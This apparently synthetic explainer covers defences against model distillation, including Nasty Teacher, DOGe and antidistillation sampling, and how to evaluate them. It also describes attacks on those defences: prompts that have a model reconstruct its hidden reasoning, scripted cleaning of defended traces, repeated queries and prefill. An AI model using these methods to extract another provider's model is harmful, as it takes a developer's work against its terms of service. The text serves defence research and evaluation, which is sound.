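# Defences against model distillation: changing the model compared with changing its outputs

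## What distillation takes from a model, and where a defence can act

Model distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models, mostly to get a small, cheap version of a large one. Some also sell the technique. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

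Distillation also works when the teacher belongs to somebody else. Anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its responses and train on them, even if the terms of service forbid it. A provider can try to make those responses less useful for training by changing the model in advance, or by leaving the model unchanged and altering, rewriting or withholding its outputs.

### How a language model picks its next token

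A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again for the next position.

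Suppose a model is solving an invented problem in which a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 rolls, and the question is how many are left. The model has written "7 × 12 =", and for simplicity we consider only three continuations, 84, 74 and 82, with logits of 6, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At temperature 2 they are 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3%. The higher temperature keeps the order the same but flattens the distribution, which makes the differences among the unlikely tokens easier to see.

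### Learning from probabilities, and from text alone

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that the probabilities a good classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. It is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and the ratios between such probabilities show how the classifier generalises. So they trained the student to match all the teacher's probabilities, the "soft targets", and raised the temperature for both models during training.

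"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student also had to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s, yet it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after a single bias term was corrected. It had learned the digit's shape from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

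A single training step shows where the extra information comes from. At temperature 1, training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. Suppose the student gives 84 a probability of 60%, and 74 and 82 a probability of 20% each. Compared with the teacher's full distribution, the student's probability is about 35 points too low for 84, 15 too high for 74 and 19 too high for 82, so the student learns that 82 is a worse mistake than 74.

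Most paid services return no such distribution. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from closed models, describes text-only access as the practical reality with systems such as GPT-5 or Claude. The copier then sees the token "84" and nothing about its rivals. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the soft target collapses into a vector with a one at the sampled token and zeros everywhere else, and the training loss for that position shrinks to

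$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{sampled token})$$

where $p$ is the student's probability. In the example the gaps become 40 points up for 84 and 20 down for each of the others, so the student can no longer tell the near miss from the wild one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loss of "dark knowledge", the information in the improbable tokens, as the main drawback of distilling through a paid interface.

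A copier who sees only text can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more samples. A teacher that gives 74 a probability of 4.7% will write 74 about once in 21 samples, so with enough samples, training on text pulls the student towards the same distribution as training on the probabilities would. Changing which tokens the teacher outputs therefore changes what the student learns, and every defence that changes outputs depends on this.

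*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, points out that a teacher's written output mixes its decisions with its phrasing and tone. A small student trained on this text has to learn both, so some of its training goes towards imitating a writing style it would never have produced itself.

Training on a teacher's text is supervised fine-tuning on examples the teacher wrote. The developer takes an existing model and adjusts its weights (the network's learned numbers) so that each token in an example of a good response becomes more probable given the tokens before it.

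In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a problem instead of imitating examples. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand usually helps because, as CNAS explains, a model that can already solve more of the problems has more successes to learn from. A copier may well run reinforcement learning after distillation for this reason.

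### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

For the baker's problem, a bare answer gives the student one token to learn from, 25. The student has to learn how to get from the question to that number without being shown a method, and many wrong methods also produce 25. A reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, splits the problem into smaller predictions. "7 × 12 = 84" is easy to predict from the question, and "84 − 59 = 25" is easy to predict after that. Each step is a training target, and the student practises a procedure that also works for 8 trays and 70 rolls sold.

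Developers who train student models and providers of teacher models both value reasoning traces. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites several recent projects that fine-tuned students on a teacher's traces to improve the students' reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body for AI developers, names traces as a prime target for copiers and notes that companies typically obscure the full reasoning from users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called transcripts of Claude's reasoning the "most valuable kind of data" for distillers in an October 2026 post, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

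A copier can also use a teacher in other ways. CNAS lists four: generating synthetic problems and solutions, extracting reasoning, cleaning data, and grading another model's attempts to supply the score in reinforcement learning. OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning towards pipelines that combine several of these uses, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. This limits what a defence of the trace can achieve, because a grade is a kind of answer, and a defence that keeps the teacher's answers accurate also keeps its grades accurate.

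### The campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026

Distillation can involve a very large amount of text. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had put more than 16 million exchanges through Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

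The post's account of the prompts matters more for choosing a defence. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Such prompts produce reasoning traces even if the provider hides the original ones. In a later phase, Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

These are Anthropic's own allegations. Its post describes the kinds of evidence it has (IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by industry partners) but doesn't reproduce the records. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. CNN reported that it had asked all three laboratories for comment (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Mint reported the same month that they had not responded publicly (*American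 labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*). China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected similar accusations by US government agencies as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

It is also unclear how much the exchanges were worth as training data. CNAS cite an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that 16 million exchanges come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. They compare this with the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the whole fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1 model, and conclude that even a third of the exchanges would be larger by orders of magnitude. That seems overstated, since a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The shares were also very unequal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges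 come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set, while MiniMax's share would be far larger than that set.

Nobody outside the laboratories can say what the student models gained from distillation. Measuring this would require training the same base model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS concedes that analysts have neither the models nor the data.

### Where a provider can act

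Anthropic's post mentions work on safeguards that would make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". These two goals are hard to meet together because the copier poses as a customer and receives the same outputs. A provider can try to identify copiers and refuse them service. For the responses it does send, it can intervene at four points along the path from the network to the screen.

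A defence can change the teacher's weights. The provider trains the teacher further before release so that it still reaches the right answers but writes reasoning traces that a student model learns little from. Every response then comes from the altered model.

**The choice of tokens.** The provider leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the probabilities just before each token is drawn. Suppose the model has written "7 × 12 = 84." and the next word could be "Subtract", with a logit of 2.0, or "Roughly", with 1.6. Between the two, "Subtract" has a 60% chance. If the defence has marked the "Roughly" continuation as less useful for training a student model and adds 1 to its logit, the chance of "Subtract" falls to 35%. The defence would leave the token "84" alone, since a different number would probably make the answer wrong.

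A defence can act on the finished text. The teacher writes its normal trace, and a second program, often another language model, edits the trace before it leaves the provider's servers.

A defence can act when the provider decides how much of the teacher's reasoning to show. The teacher reasons as usual, but the provider sends out only a summary or only the answer.

Here is how the baker's problem might change in each case. The wordings are invented, and only an experiment can show whether a particular wording harms a student.

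| Where the provider acts | Text that goes out | What the user has | What the copier has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 59 = 25. Answer: 25" | The answer, and every step to check | Two clean steps and an answer |
| The weights | "Seven dozen less 59. Answer: 25" | The answer, with the arithmetic left to redo | An example that skips the steps a weak student needs |
| The choice of tokens | "7 × 12 = 84. Roughly 60 sold leaves 24, and one back makes 25. Answer: 25" | The answer, by a longer route that still checks | A detour that the defence picked as a poor lesson |
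| The finished text | "Baked: 84. Sold: 59. Left: 25. Answer: 25" | The answer and the subtotals | Subtotals without the operations that connect them |
| The decision to show it | "Answer: 25" | The answer | One question paired with one answer |

In every row of the table, the user and the copier receive the same text but use it differently. A user who only wants the number loses nothing, while one who wants to audit the working or learn from it loses some of what the copier loses. The copier can ask again, and in the last row he can request an explanation as part of the answer, much as in the prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

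A defence that works through the weights is a model-modifying defence. One that works on the choice of tokens, on the finished text or on what the provider displays is an output-level defence, and the kind that acts while the text is still being generated is a decoding-time defence. The line between the families is clear enough at the extremes. Nobody would confuse retraining a model with hiding its reasoning. In the middle it blurs, because a provider can also train a small add-on that runs beside an unchanged teacher and adjusts its logits. Written out, the add-on and the decoding rule do the same thing:

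$$z_i' = z_i + \delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the correction to the logit of token $i$, such as the 1 that went to "Roughly". An add-on computes the correction using parameters that the provider trained in advance on many examples and that stay fixed while the service runs. A decoding rule works out the correction separately at each position, for instance by estimating how much the candidate token would help a proxy student, a model the defender uses in place of the copier's unknown one. Someone who sees only the text can't directly tell which method produced it. A provider could also move a decoding rule into the teacher's weights by generating a large body of text under the rule and training the teacher on it.

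The add-on belongs with the model-modifying defences because the provider trains it beforehand, even though the teacher's own weights never change. Training in advance means most of the computation happens before the first query, but it commits the provider to the student model it assumed at the time. If the provider instead computes the correction for each token, it can change the rule between requests, but every token the service generates requires extra computation.

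## How to measure whether a defence works

To test a defence, researchers take the role of the copier, usually called the attacker. They collect the teacher's defended outputs, train a student on them and measure how well the student does on a set of problems. The score depends a lot on how much effort they put into the attack. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) observes that existing studies largely assume naive distillation, in which the attacker trains on the outputs as received. A low score could therefore mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak.

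### Describing the attacker

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose that every test of a defence should state its threat model, a description of the attacker's powers, in three parts. The query budget, Q, is the number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher. The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has available. The interface profile, P, describes what the provider's interface accepts and returns. Q and D are separate because good prompts take effort to write, while extra calls mostly take money and accounts that the provider hasn't banned. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 calls can send every prompt twice and keep the better response.

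An interface may return the teacher's probabilities, full traces, summaries or just answers, and a result for one of these doesn't carry over to the others. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the attacker sees the teacher's logits and also trains on the correct answers from the dataset. Results also depend on what the interface accepts. Some services offer prefill, which lets the caller write the first words of the model's response. According to Libon and colleagues, DeepSeek supports prefill, and Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

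These evaluations leave out the cost of anything the attacker does on its own machines, including cleaning the traces and training the student model, because the provider has no control over it. This is reasonable if the attacker is a rival laboratory, but it probably overestimates what a small team can do.

Which of two defences protects better can depend on the student model used to test them. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, tested a trained add-on that corrects the logits of an unchanged teacher. They compared it with antidistillation sampling, a decoding-time defence that favours tokens a proxy student would learn badly from. Both defences left the teacher at about 79% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. A Gemma student scored 28.6% after training on the add-on's traces and 35.1% after training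 on traces from antidistillation sampling, so the add-on protected better. A Qwen student scored 71.8% and 68.2% respectively, so antidistillation sampling protected better against that student.

A threat model should also specify whether the attacker keeps training after distillation. Earlier evaluations stop after distillation, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, so they do not measure the effect of later reinforcement learning.

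### What to record

Teacher accuracy is the share of test problems that the defended teacher gets right, and it is a proxy for the quality of the answers customers receive. Student accuracy is the same measure for the student after distillation. When accuracy is high, a small drop can matter more than it seems to. For example, a teacher that falls from 90% to 80% gives customers twice as many wrong answers.

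Accuracy covers only the final answer, so an evaluation also has to check the reasoning trace. Dao and colleagues asked a language model to rate the fluency of 100 traces per setting, ignoring whether the mathematics was right. They also inspected 100 traces by hand, with the name of the defence hidden, to see whether the steps were correct and complete and led to the stated answer. Both checks are necessary because a fluent trace can contain a false step. With antidistillation sampling, 9 of the 40 correct answers in the sample had reasoning that failed at least one manual check, compared with 6 of 42 for the add-on. These samples are too small to show whether the two failure rates really differ.

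A language model's ratings need checking against a person's. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues had one person rate 30 traces without knowing which teacher wrote them. The model's ratings differed from the person's by an average of 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

An evaluation should report the time and memory needed per answer, on the same hardware with and without the defence. Speed per token is a poor substitute because it misses changes in the length of the answers. In the measurements by Dao and colleagues, antidistillation sampling produced tokens at 56% of the undefended speed, but a batch of 64 answers took 3.5 times as long. The two figures imply that the answers had also become nearly twice as long.

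### Three baselines

A defence can't leave an attacker with a worse model than it started with if the attacker tests its student. In the same experiments, a Llama student solved 43.5% of the GSM8K problems before distillation and, in one run, 34.2% after training on traces from the add-on's strongest setting. An attacker who saw that drop would throw the traces away and keep the original model.

The starting score also has to be fair. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Llama student scored 25.6% before distillation, about what it would get by guessing among four options, and 51.2% after training on ordinary traces. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format the test expects. If so, the attacker could have got that part from free data, and it would be fairer to measure the starting score after the student has trained on some.

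**The student trained on undefended traces** gives the score the attacker would have reached if the provider had done nothing. This score has to come from the same student, prompts and training procedure as the defended score, or the difference between them may not be due to the defence.

A provider can make traces noisier simply by raising the sampling temperature, so a purpose-built defence has to do better than that. Very high temperatures are easy to beat. When Dao and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.0% to 52.5%, but the student trained on its output still reached 54.1%, so the change hurt customers far more than the copier. Mild settings are a harder test. Averaged over three runs, antidistillation sampling at its weakest setting left the teacher at 89.2% and the student at 60.5%. Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.9 gave 89.4% and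 57.5%, so the defence had no advantage over ordinary sampling at that setting.

### The share of the gain that a defence removes

These baselines make it possible to express a defence's effect as a share of what distillation would have given the attacker:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{defended}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{before}}$ is the student's accuracy before distillation, $S_{\text{clean}}$ is its accuracy after training on undefended traces, and $S_{\text{defended}}$ is its accuracy after training on defended ones. An R of 0% means the defence removed none of the gain from distillation, and 100% means it removed all of it. Values above 100% are best read as 100%, for the reason given above. A negative value means the student learned more from the defended traces than from the undefended ones.

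In an invented example, a student scores 40% before distillation, 60% after training on clean traces and 50% after training on traces from defence A, so R = (60 − 50) / (60 − 40) = 50%. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) uses a simpler ratio, the defended score divided by the clean one. Here that ratio is 83%, which makes the defence look weak because it includes the 40 points the student scored before distillation.

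R should always appear beside the teacher's loss of accuracy, since a provider could reach an R of 100% by making the teacher output gibberish. Suppose the undefended teacher scores 90%, and someone tests defence A at a mild setting and defence B at a strong one. The first two rows below show the results, and the last two show the results when each defence is adjusted to match the other's original teacher accuracy. All the figures are invented.

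| Defence and setting | Teacher accuracy | Teacher's loss | Student accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mild | 85% | 5 points | 50% | 50% |
| B, strong | 75% | 15 points | 44% | 80% |
| A, strong | 75% | 15 points | 42% | 90% |
| B, mild | 85% | 5 points | 54% | 30% |

A removes more of the gain than B when teacher accuracy is the same, at both 85% and 75%. B looks much better in the first two rows only because its tester allowed it to do three times as much damage to the teacher. Comparing defences at equal teacher accuracy avoids this mistake.

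R is unstable when distillation doesn't help the student much. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Dao and colleagues' Llama student improved only from 9.7% to 14.1% with ordinary traces. A one-point change in the student's accuracy then changes R by 23 percentage points, and a one-point difference could easily be chance.

### Curves instead of single points

Most defences have adjustable strength. Researchers can run a defence at several strengths and plot a utility-distillability curve, with teacher accuracy (utility to the customer) on the horizontal axis and student accuracy (what the copier obtains through distillation) on the vertical axis. At a given teacher accuracy, a lower curve means a better defence.

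The table below gives Dao and colleagues' GSM8K results, averaged over three runs. R is calculated from their figures, using 43.5% as the score before distillation and 57.5% as the clean score.

| Setting | Add-on: teacher / student | Add-on: R | Antidistillation sampling: teacher / student | Antidistillation sampling: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.4% / 56.1% | 10% | 89.2% / 60.5% | −21% |
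| Second | 83.0% / 52.2% | 38% | 84.5% / 56.3% | 9% |
| Third | 79.9% / 47.7% | 70% | 79.1% / 50.8% | 48% |
| Strongest | 68.2% / 39.2% | 131% | 66.3% / 40.4% | 122% |

At about 79 to 80% teacher accuracy, the add-on removes 70% of the gain. But someone who compared the add-on's second setting with antidistillation sampling's third would conclude that antidistillation sampling removes more, because it removes 48% and the add-on removes 38%. These real measurements show the same problem as the invented example.

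A single data point can also mislead because training is noisy. In one run at the strongest setting, the add-on's student scored 4.4 points below the student from antidistillation sampling. Over three runs, the average difference was 1.2 points and the add-on's student accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so Dao and colleagues don't use that setting as primary evidence. The clean score also has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Moving it up or down by that much gives values of R between −5% and 22% at the add-on's weakest setting, but between 65% and 74% at the third.

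Curves may also cross. With the Qwen student, the two defences are within about a point of each other at the two mildest settings, but antidistillation sampling leads by 13 points at the strongest. Whether this matters depends on how much accuracy the provider is willing to give up. Libon and colleagues count any setting that keeps the teacher at 70% or more on GSM8K as "high-utility", which allows a drop of about 20 points. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% relative loss would probably rule out deployment. On their view, only the first row or two of the table matters in practice, and there neither defence removes even half of the gain.

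### When a defence counts as unbroken

Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can be called robust under a threat model only if the attacker in the test has fully used the powers that the threat model allows. They set no pass mark, such as a minimum R. Their experiments compare the defended student with one trained on plain temperature-sampled traces at the same teacher accuracy. If an attack raises the defended student's performance to that of the comparison student, the defence has achieved no more than ordinary sampling noise would.

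A later test of antidistillation sampling used the same models and the same 5,231 GSM8K prompts as the defence's original evaluation. In the original evaluation, the attacker sent each prompt once and trained on every response. Student accuracy fell by about 40% while teacher accuracy fell by about 20%, and at the stronger settings the student scored lower than it had before distillation.

Antidistillation sampling often makes the teacher repeat a nonsense token until it reaches the length limit. The first attack used a short script to delete these repeats. With this cleaning alone, the student finished above its starting score at every high-utility setting. The original threat model allowed this cleaning, so the original result overstated the protection.

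They then gave the attacker more calls but no new prompts, and it used the extra calls to repeat prompts the teacher had answered wrongly. With twice as many calls as prompts, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest of the five settings tested.

Libon and colleagues suggest a "matched-utility budget" as a fair limit on the attacker's calls. It allows as many calls as a legitimate customer would need to get a correct answer to every prompt. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a defended teacher always solves half the problems and solves each of the others half the time. The customer needs one call for each problem in the first group and an average of two for each in the second. That averages 1.5 calls per prompt, so the budget for 5,231 prompts would be about 7,850 calls. A stronger defence makes the teacher fail more often, which increases the number of calls the attacker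 is allowed. At the stronger high-utility settings, a student trained with this budget recovered almost all the performance it had lost to the defence.

This argument assumes that customers can recognise a wrong answer and retry. An attacker working through GSM8K can check each answer against the answer key, but a customer with a new problem often has no key and will accept some wrong answers without making extra calls. The matched-utility budget is therefore more useful as a reason to test with more than one call per prompt than as an estimate of customer behaviour.

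Finally, Libon and colleagues changed the interface to allow prefill and started every response with the word "First". This raised student accuracy by about another 5 points, and with the larger query budgets the student almost fully recovered at every high-utility setting. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's preferred token most often where no token is clearly the most likely. Fixing the opening word makes the tokens that follow more predictable, so the defence has fewer opportunities to change them.

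The same defence can therefore look strong or nearly useless, depending on Q and P. The prefill result is decisive only for a provider that offers prefill. Q and P can also change which of two defences ranks higher. Allouah and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with their own decoding-time defence, which needs less compute, at a teacher accuracy of about 82%. A student that trained on all traces equally scored 34% against antidistillation sampling and 39% against their defence, while one that gave more weight to the useful traces scored 52% and 49%.

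Libon and colleagues recommend that threat models use budgets based on what a real attacker could afford, compared with its next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. The size of a benchmark is a poor guide to that budget. They also recommend that researchers who propose a defence report results for several threat models, and that providers test the interface they actually run and repeat the test whenever it changes. Even then, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because someone else may find a better attack.

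## Retraining the teacher so that its outputs teach badly

Retraining a teacher to resist distillation began with image classifiers. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Nasty Teacher, a classifier that is about as accurate as an ordinary one but gives misleading probabilities to the wrong classes. In an ordinary teacher, these small probabilities carry the "dark knowledge" that helped Hinton and colleagues' student models, so a student that copies them from a Nasty Teacher should perform worse.

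### How the Nasty Teacher is trained

The provider first trains an ordinary network and freezes it. It then trains a second network, usually with the same architecture, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y \;-\; \omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}\,\|\,q^{(\tau)}\big)$$

for each image. Here $p$ stands for the new network's probabilities, $p_y$ for the one it gives to the correct class, and $q$ for the frozen network's probabilities. The superscript means that a temperature $\tau$ has softened them.

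The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the correct class becomes more probable, so minimising it protects accuracy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. This term is subtracted, so training pushes the new network's probabilities away from those of the ordinary network. The weight $\omega$ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for a larger divergence, and $\tau^2$ compensates for the weaker gradients that softened probabilities produce.

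Suppose the image shows a dog, the only classes are dog, cat and truck, and $\tau$ is 1. The frozen network gives these classes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The table compares four outputs that the new network might learn (all numbers are invented).

| Dog / cat / truck | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Loss, ω = 0.1 | Loss, ω = 1 | Loss, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
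| 90% / 1% / 9% | 0.11 | 0.18 | **0.09** | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| 55% / 1% / 44% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.46 | **−0.77** | −2.15 |
| 1% / 1% / 98% | 4.61 | 4.43 | 4.16 | 0.18 | **−4.25** |

When the weight ω is 0.1, the output with the lowest loss swaps cat and truck. The swap doesn't reduce accuracy, but a student that copies it learns that dogs look more like trucks than like cats. At ω = 1, the best output has two peaks, with dog still slightly ahead. At ω = 2, the best output labels the dog a truck, which makes the classifier useless to customers. The provider therefore has to keep ω low enough that the correct class still ranks first.

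Ma and colleagues' ordinary classifier put nearly all the probability on one class, while their Nasty Teacher might give high values to both bird and dog. The features entering the last layer looked much the same in both networks, which suggested that the Nasty Teacher's training had mainly changed the last layer's weights.

### What it did to students, and how much they got back

Ma and colleagues tested the defence on three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The students trained mostly on the teacher's probabilities, with a weight of 0.9, and partly on the correct labels. These are some of the results:

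| Images | Teacher, ordinary → Nasty | Student | Student alone | With ordinary teacher | With Nasty Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% → 94.6% | Plain five-layer network | 86.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% → 77.1% | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% → 77.1% | MobileNetV2 | 69.1% | 72.8% | 3.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.8% → 60.2% | ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 62.4% | 54.5% |

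According to the paper's introduction, the teacher loses less than 1% accuracy, but the loss reached 2.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The damage to students varied far more. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while some larger students lost only a few points.

The drop to 3.4% overstates the protection, since an attacker with labelled images could still reach 69.1% without the teacher. The defence deprives that attacker of only the 3.7 points that an ordinary teacher would have added.

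A year later, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, recovered much of the lost learning. They reported an improvement of up to 68.63 percentage points, with a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 rising from 3.03% to 71.66%. The same student scored 68.90% with no teacher, so most of that rise only undid the collapse. It scored 72.22% with an undefended teacher, so against their method the defence removed only 17% of the gain from distillation. In a few other teacher-student pairings, the student did better than it had with an undefended teacher.

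Jandial and colleagues also proposed a stronger Nasty Teacher. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy under ordinary distillation from 79.73% to 73.23%, and the teacher's accuracy fell from 94.28% to 92.99%.

### Why misleading probabilities don't protect text

For a provider of language models, both papers are now mostly of historical interest, because they assume that the copier receives the teacher's probabilities. An ordinary user of a classifier takes the most probable class and ignores the other probabilities, so the provider can corrupt those with little effect on that user. If the interface returns only the label, the copier gets the same label from the original teacher and the retrained one, and never receives the corrupted probabilities.

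The same is true of a language model that always emits its most probable token. As long as the defence doesn't change which token that is, the text stays the same and a student can learn from it as before. When the service samples its tokens, the corrupted probabilities cause mistakes in the text. Sampling from the two-peaked output above would give "truck" 44% of the time, for customers and copiers alike.

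*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* applies a related idea to language models by adding a learned matrix that alters the teacher's logits. In one test on MATH, the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. The defence interferes only with the part of the student's loss that uses the teacher's logits, so it does not affect a copier who receives only text.

### DOGe retrains the last layer of a language model

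To protect text, a defence needs places where the wording can change without changing the answer, and a reasoning trace has many of them. *DOGe* (Defensive Output Generation; Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to change its wording in those places.

This defence retrains only the final linear layer, the LM head. At each position, the earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and the LM head multiplies this by a matrix to produce the logits. Retraining only the head takes much less compute than retraining the whole model, and the finished model needs no extra computation per token because the new head is the same size as the old one.

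The training data come from the teacher itself. Li and colleagues gave the original model questions from either GSM8K or Tulu, a general collection of instructions, and kept its responses. For each token $y_t$ in a response, the intended loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_t(y_t) \;-\; \lambda\, m_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,s_{i,t}\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token, $s_{i,t}$ is the distribution from the $i$-th of $N$ frozen proxy students, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. A temperature of 2 softens the distributions in the divergence. The first term keeps the teacher close to its original responses, including their answers. The adversarial term moves its probabilities away from what the proxies would predict.

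Anyone reimplementing DOGe may want to check the sign of that term, because the published formula conflicts with the accompanying text. The formula adds the divergence to a loss that training minimises, which would pull the teacher towards the proxies. The text says training maximises the divergence, so the version above subtracts it.

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so the adversarial training applies only to the reasoning. To find where the reasoning ends, the training code uses a special token if the model has one, and otherwise looks for phrases such as "The answer is:". The mask doesn't fully protect the answer, because the same matrix produces the logits for every position. A change to how the model predicts "12" in the reasoning can also affect how it predicts "12" in the answer, and only the first term of the loss counteracts this.

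In the baker's problem, the teacher has written "7 × 12 = 84." and gives "Subtract" a probability of 60% and "Roughly" 40%. If a proxy gives the same words 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.10. Training that moves the teacher to 35% and 65% raises the divergence to 0.48, so the adversarial term rewards the move. But if the next word in the original response was "Subtract", the first term rises from 0.51 to 1.05, and the move lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.4. The default in the experiments is 0.00003, so the experiments' code presumably scales the two terms very differently, and a provider can't expect the same value to work in its own code.

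The weakest step in the argument for DOGe is the inference that outputs unlike the proxies' predictions are bad for students to learn from. A student learns little from text it could have predicted itself, and good teaching often consists of steps that a weak student would not have taken. Li and colleagues offer a theorem that students trained on the defended outputs do worse. But the theorem assumes that outputs far from the proxies' predictions are also hard for other students to learn from, which is the point in doubt, so the case for DOGe depends on experiments.

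### Does the teacher keep its accuracy?

The main experiments applied the defence to two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, each paired with one proxy from a related model family. Training took 100 steps on GSM8K questions, with 128 examples per step. The tests were GSM8K, MATH and two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and CommonsenseQA.

Li and colleagues claim that the defence preserves or improves the teacher's performance. At the default strength, this holds for mathematics. The DeepSeek teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, and the Qwen3 teacher gained 2.1 and 1.3. But on the multiple-choice sets, the DeepSeek teacher lost 2.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.1 on CommonsenseQA.

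They suggest that adversarial training produces more robust reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the teacher was trained on GSM8K questions, and the gains appeared on GSM8K and the benchmark most similar to it. A control teacher trained with λ = 0 would help to separate these explanations, but the experiments used the unmodified model for comparison. They also used a single random seed. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at about 90% accuracy a difference of about one percentage point could be due to chance.

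The claim also depends on a narrow range of λ values. At λ = 0.00001, the teacher performed almost exactly as before, but the protection was modest. At 0.0001, about three times the default, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation and say that finding a good value takes an extensive search.

### How much do students lose?

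The reported drops in student scores are large. A Gemma student trained on the defended DeepSeek teacher's outputs scored 22.7 points lower than the comparison student on GSM8K and 39.0 points lower on CommonsenseQA. A Llama student lost between 9.0 and 20.8 points across the four tests. Students of the Qwen3 teacher lost between 8.4 and 23.1 points. Both students use a different vocabulary from the teachers and proxies, so the effect did not depend on a shared vocabulary. Adding a second proxy changed the results by less than a point.

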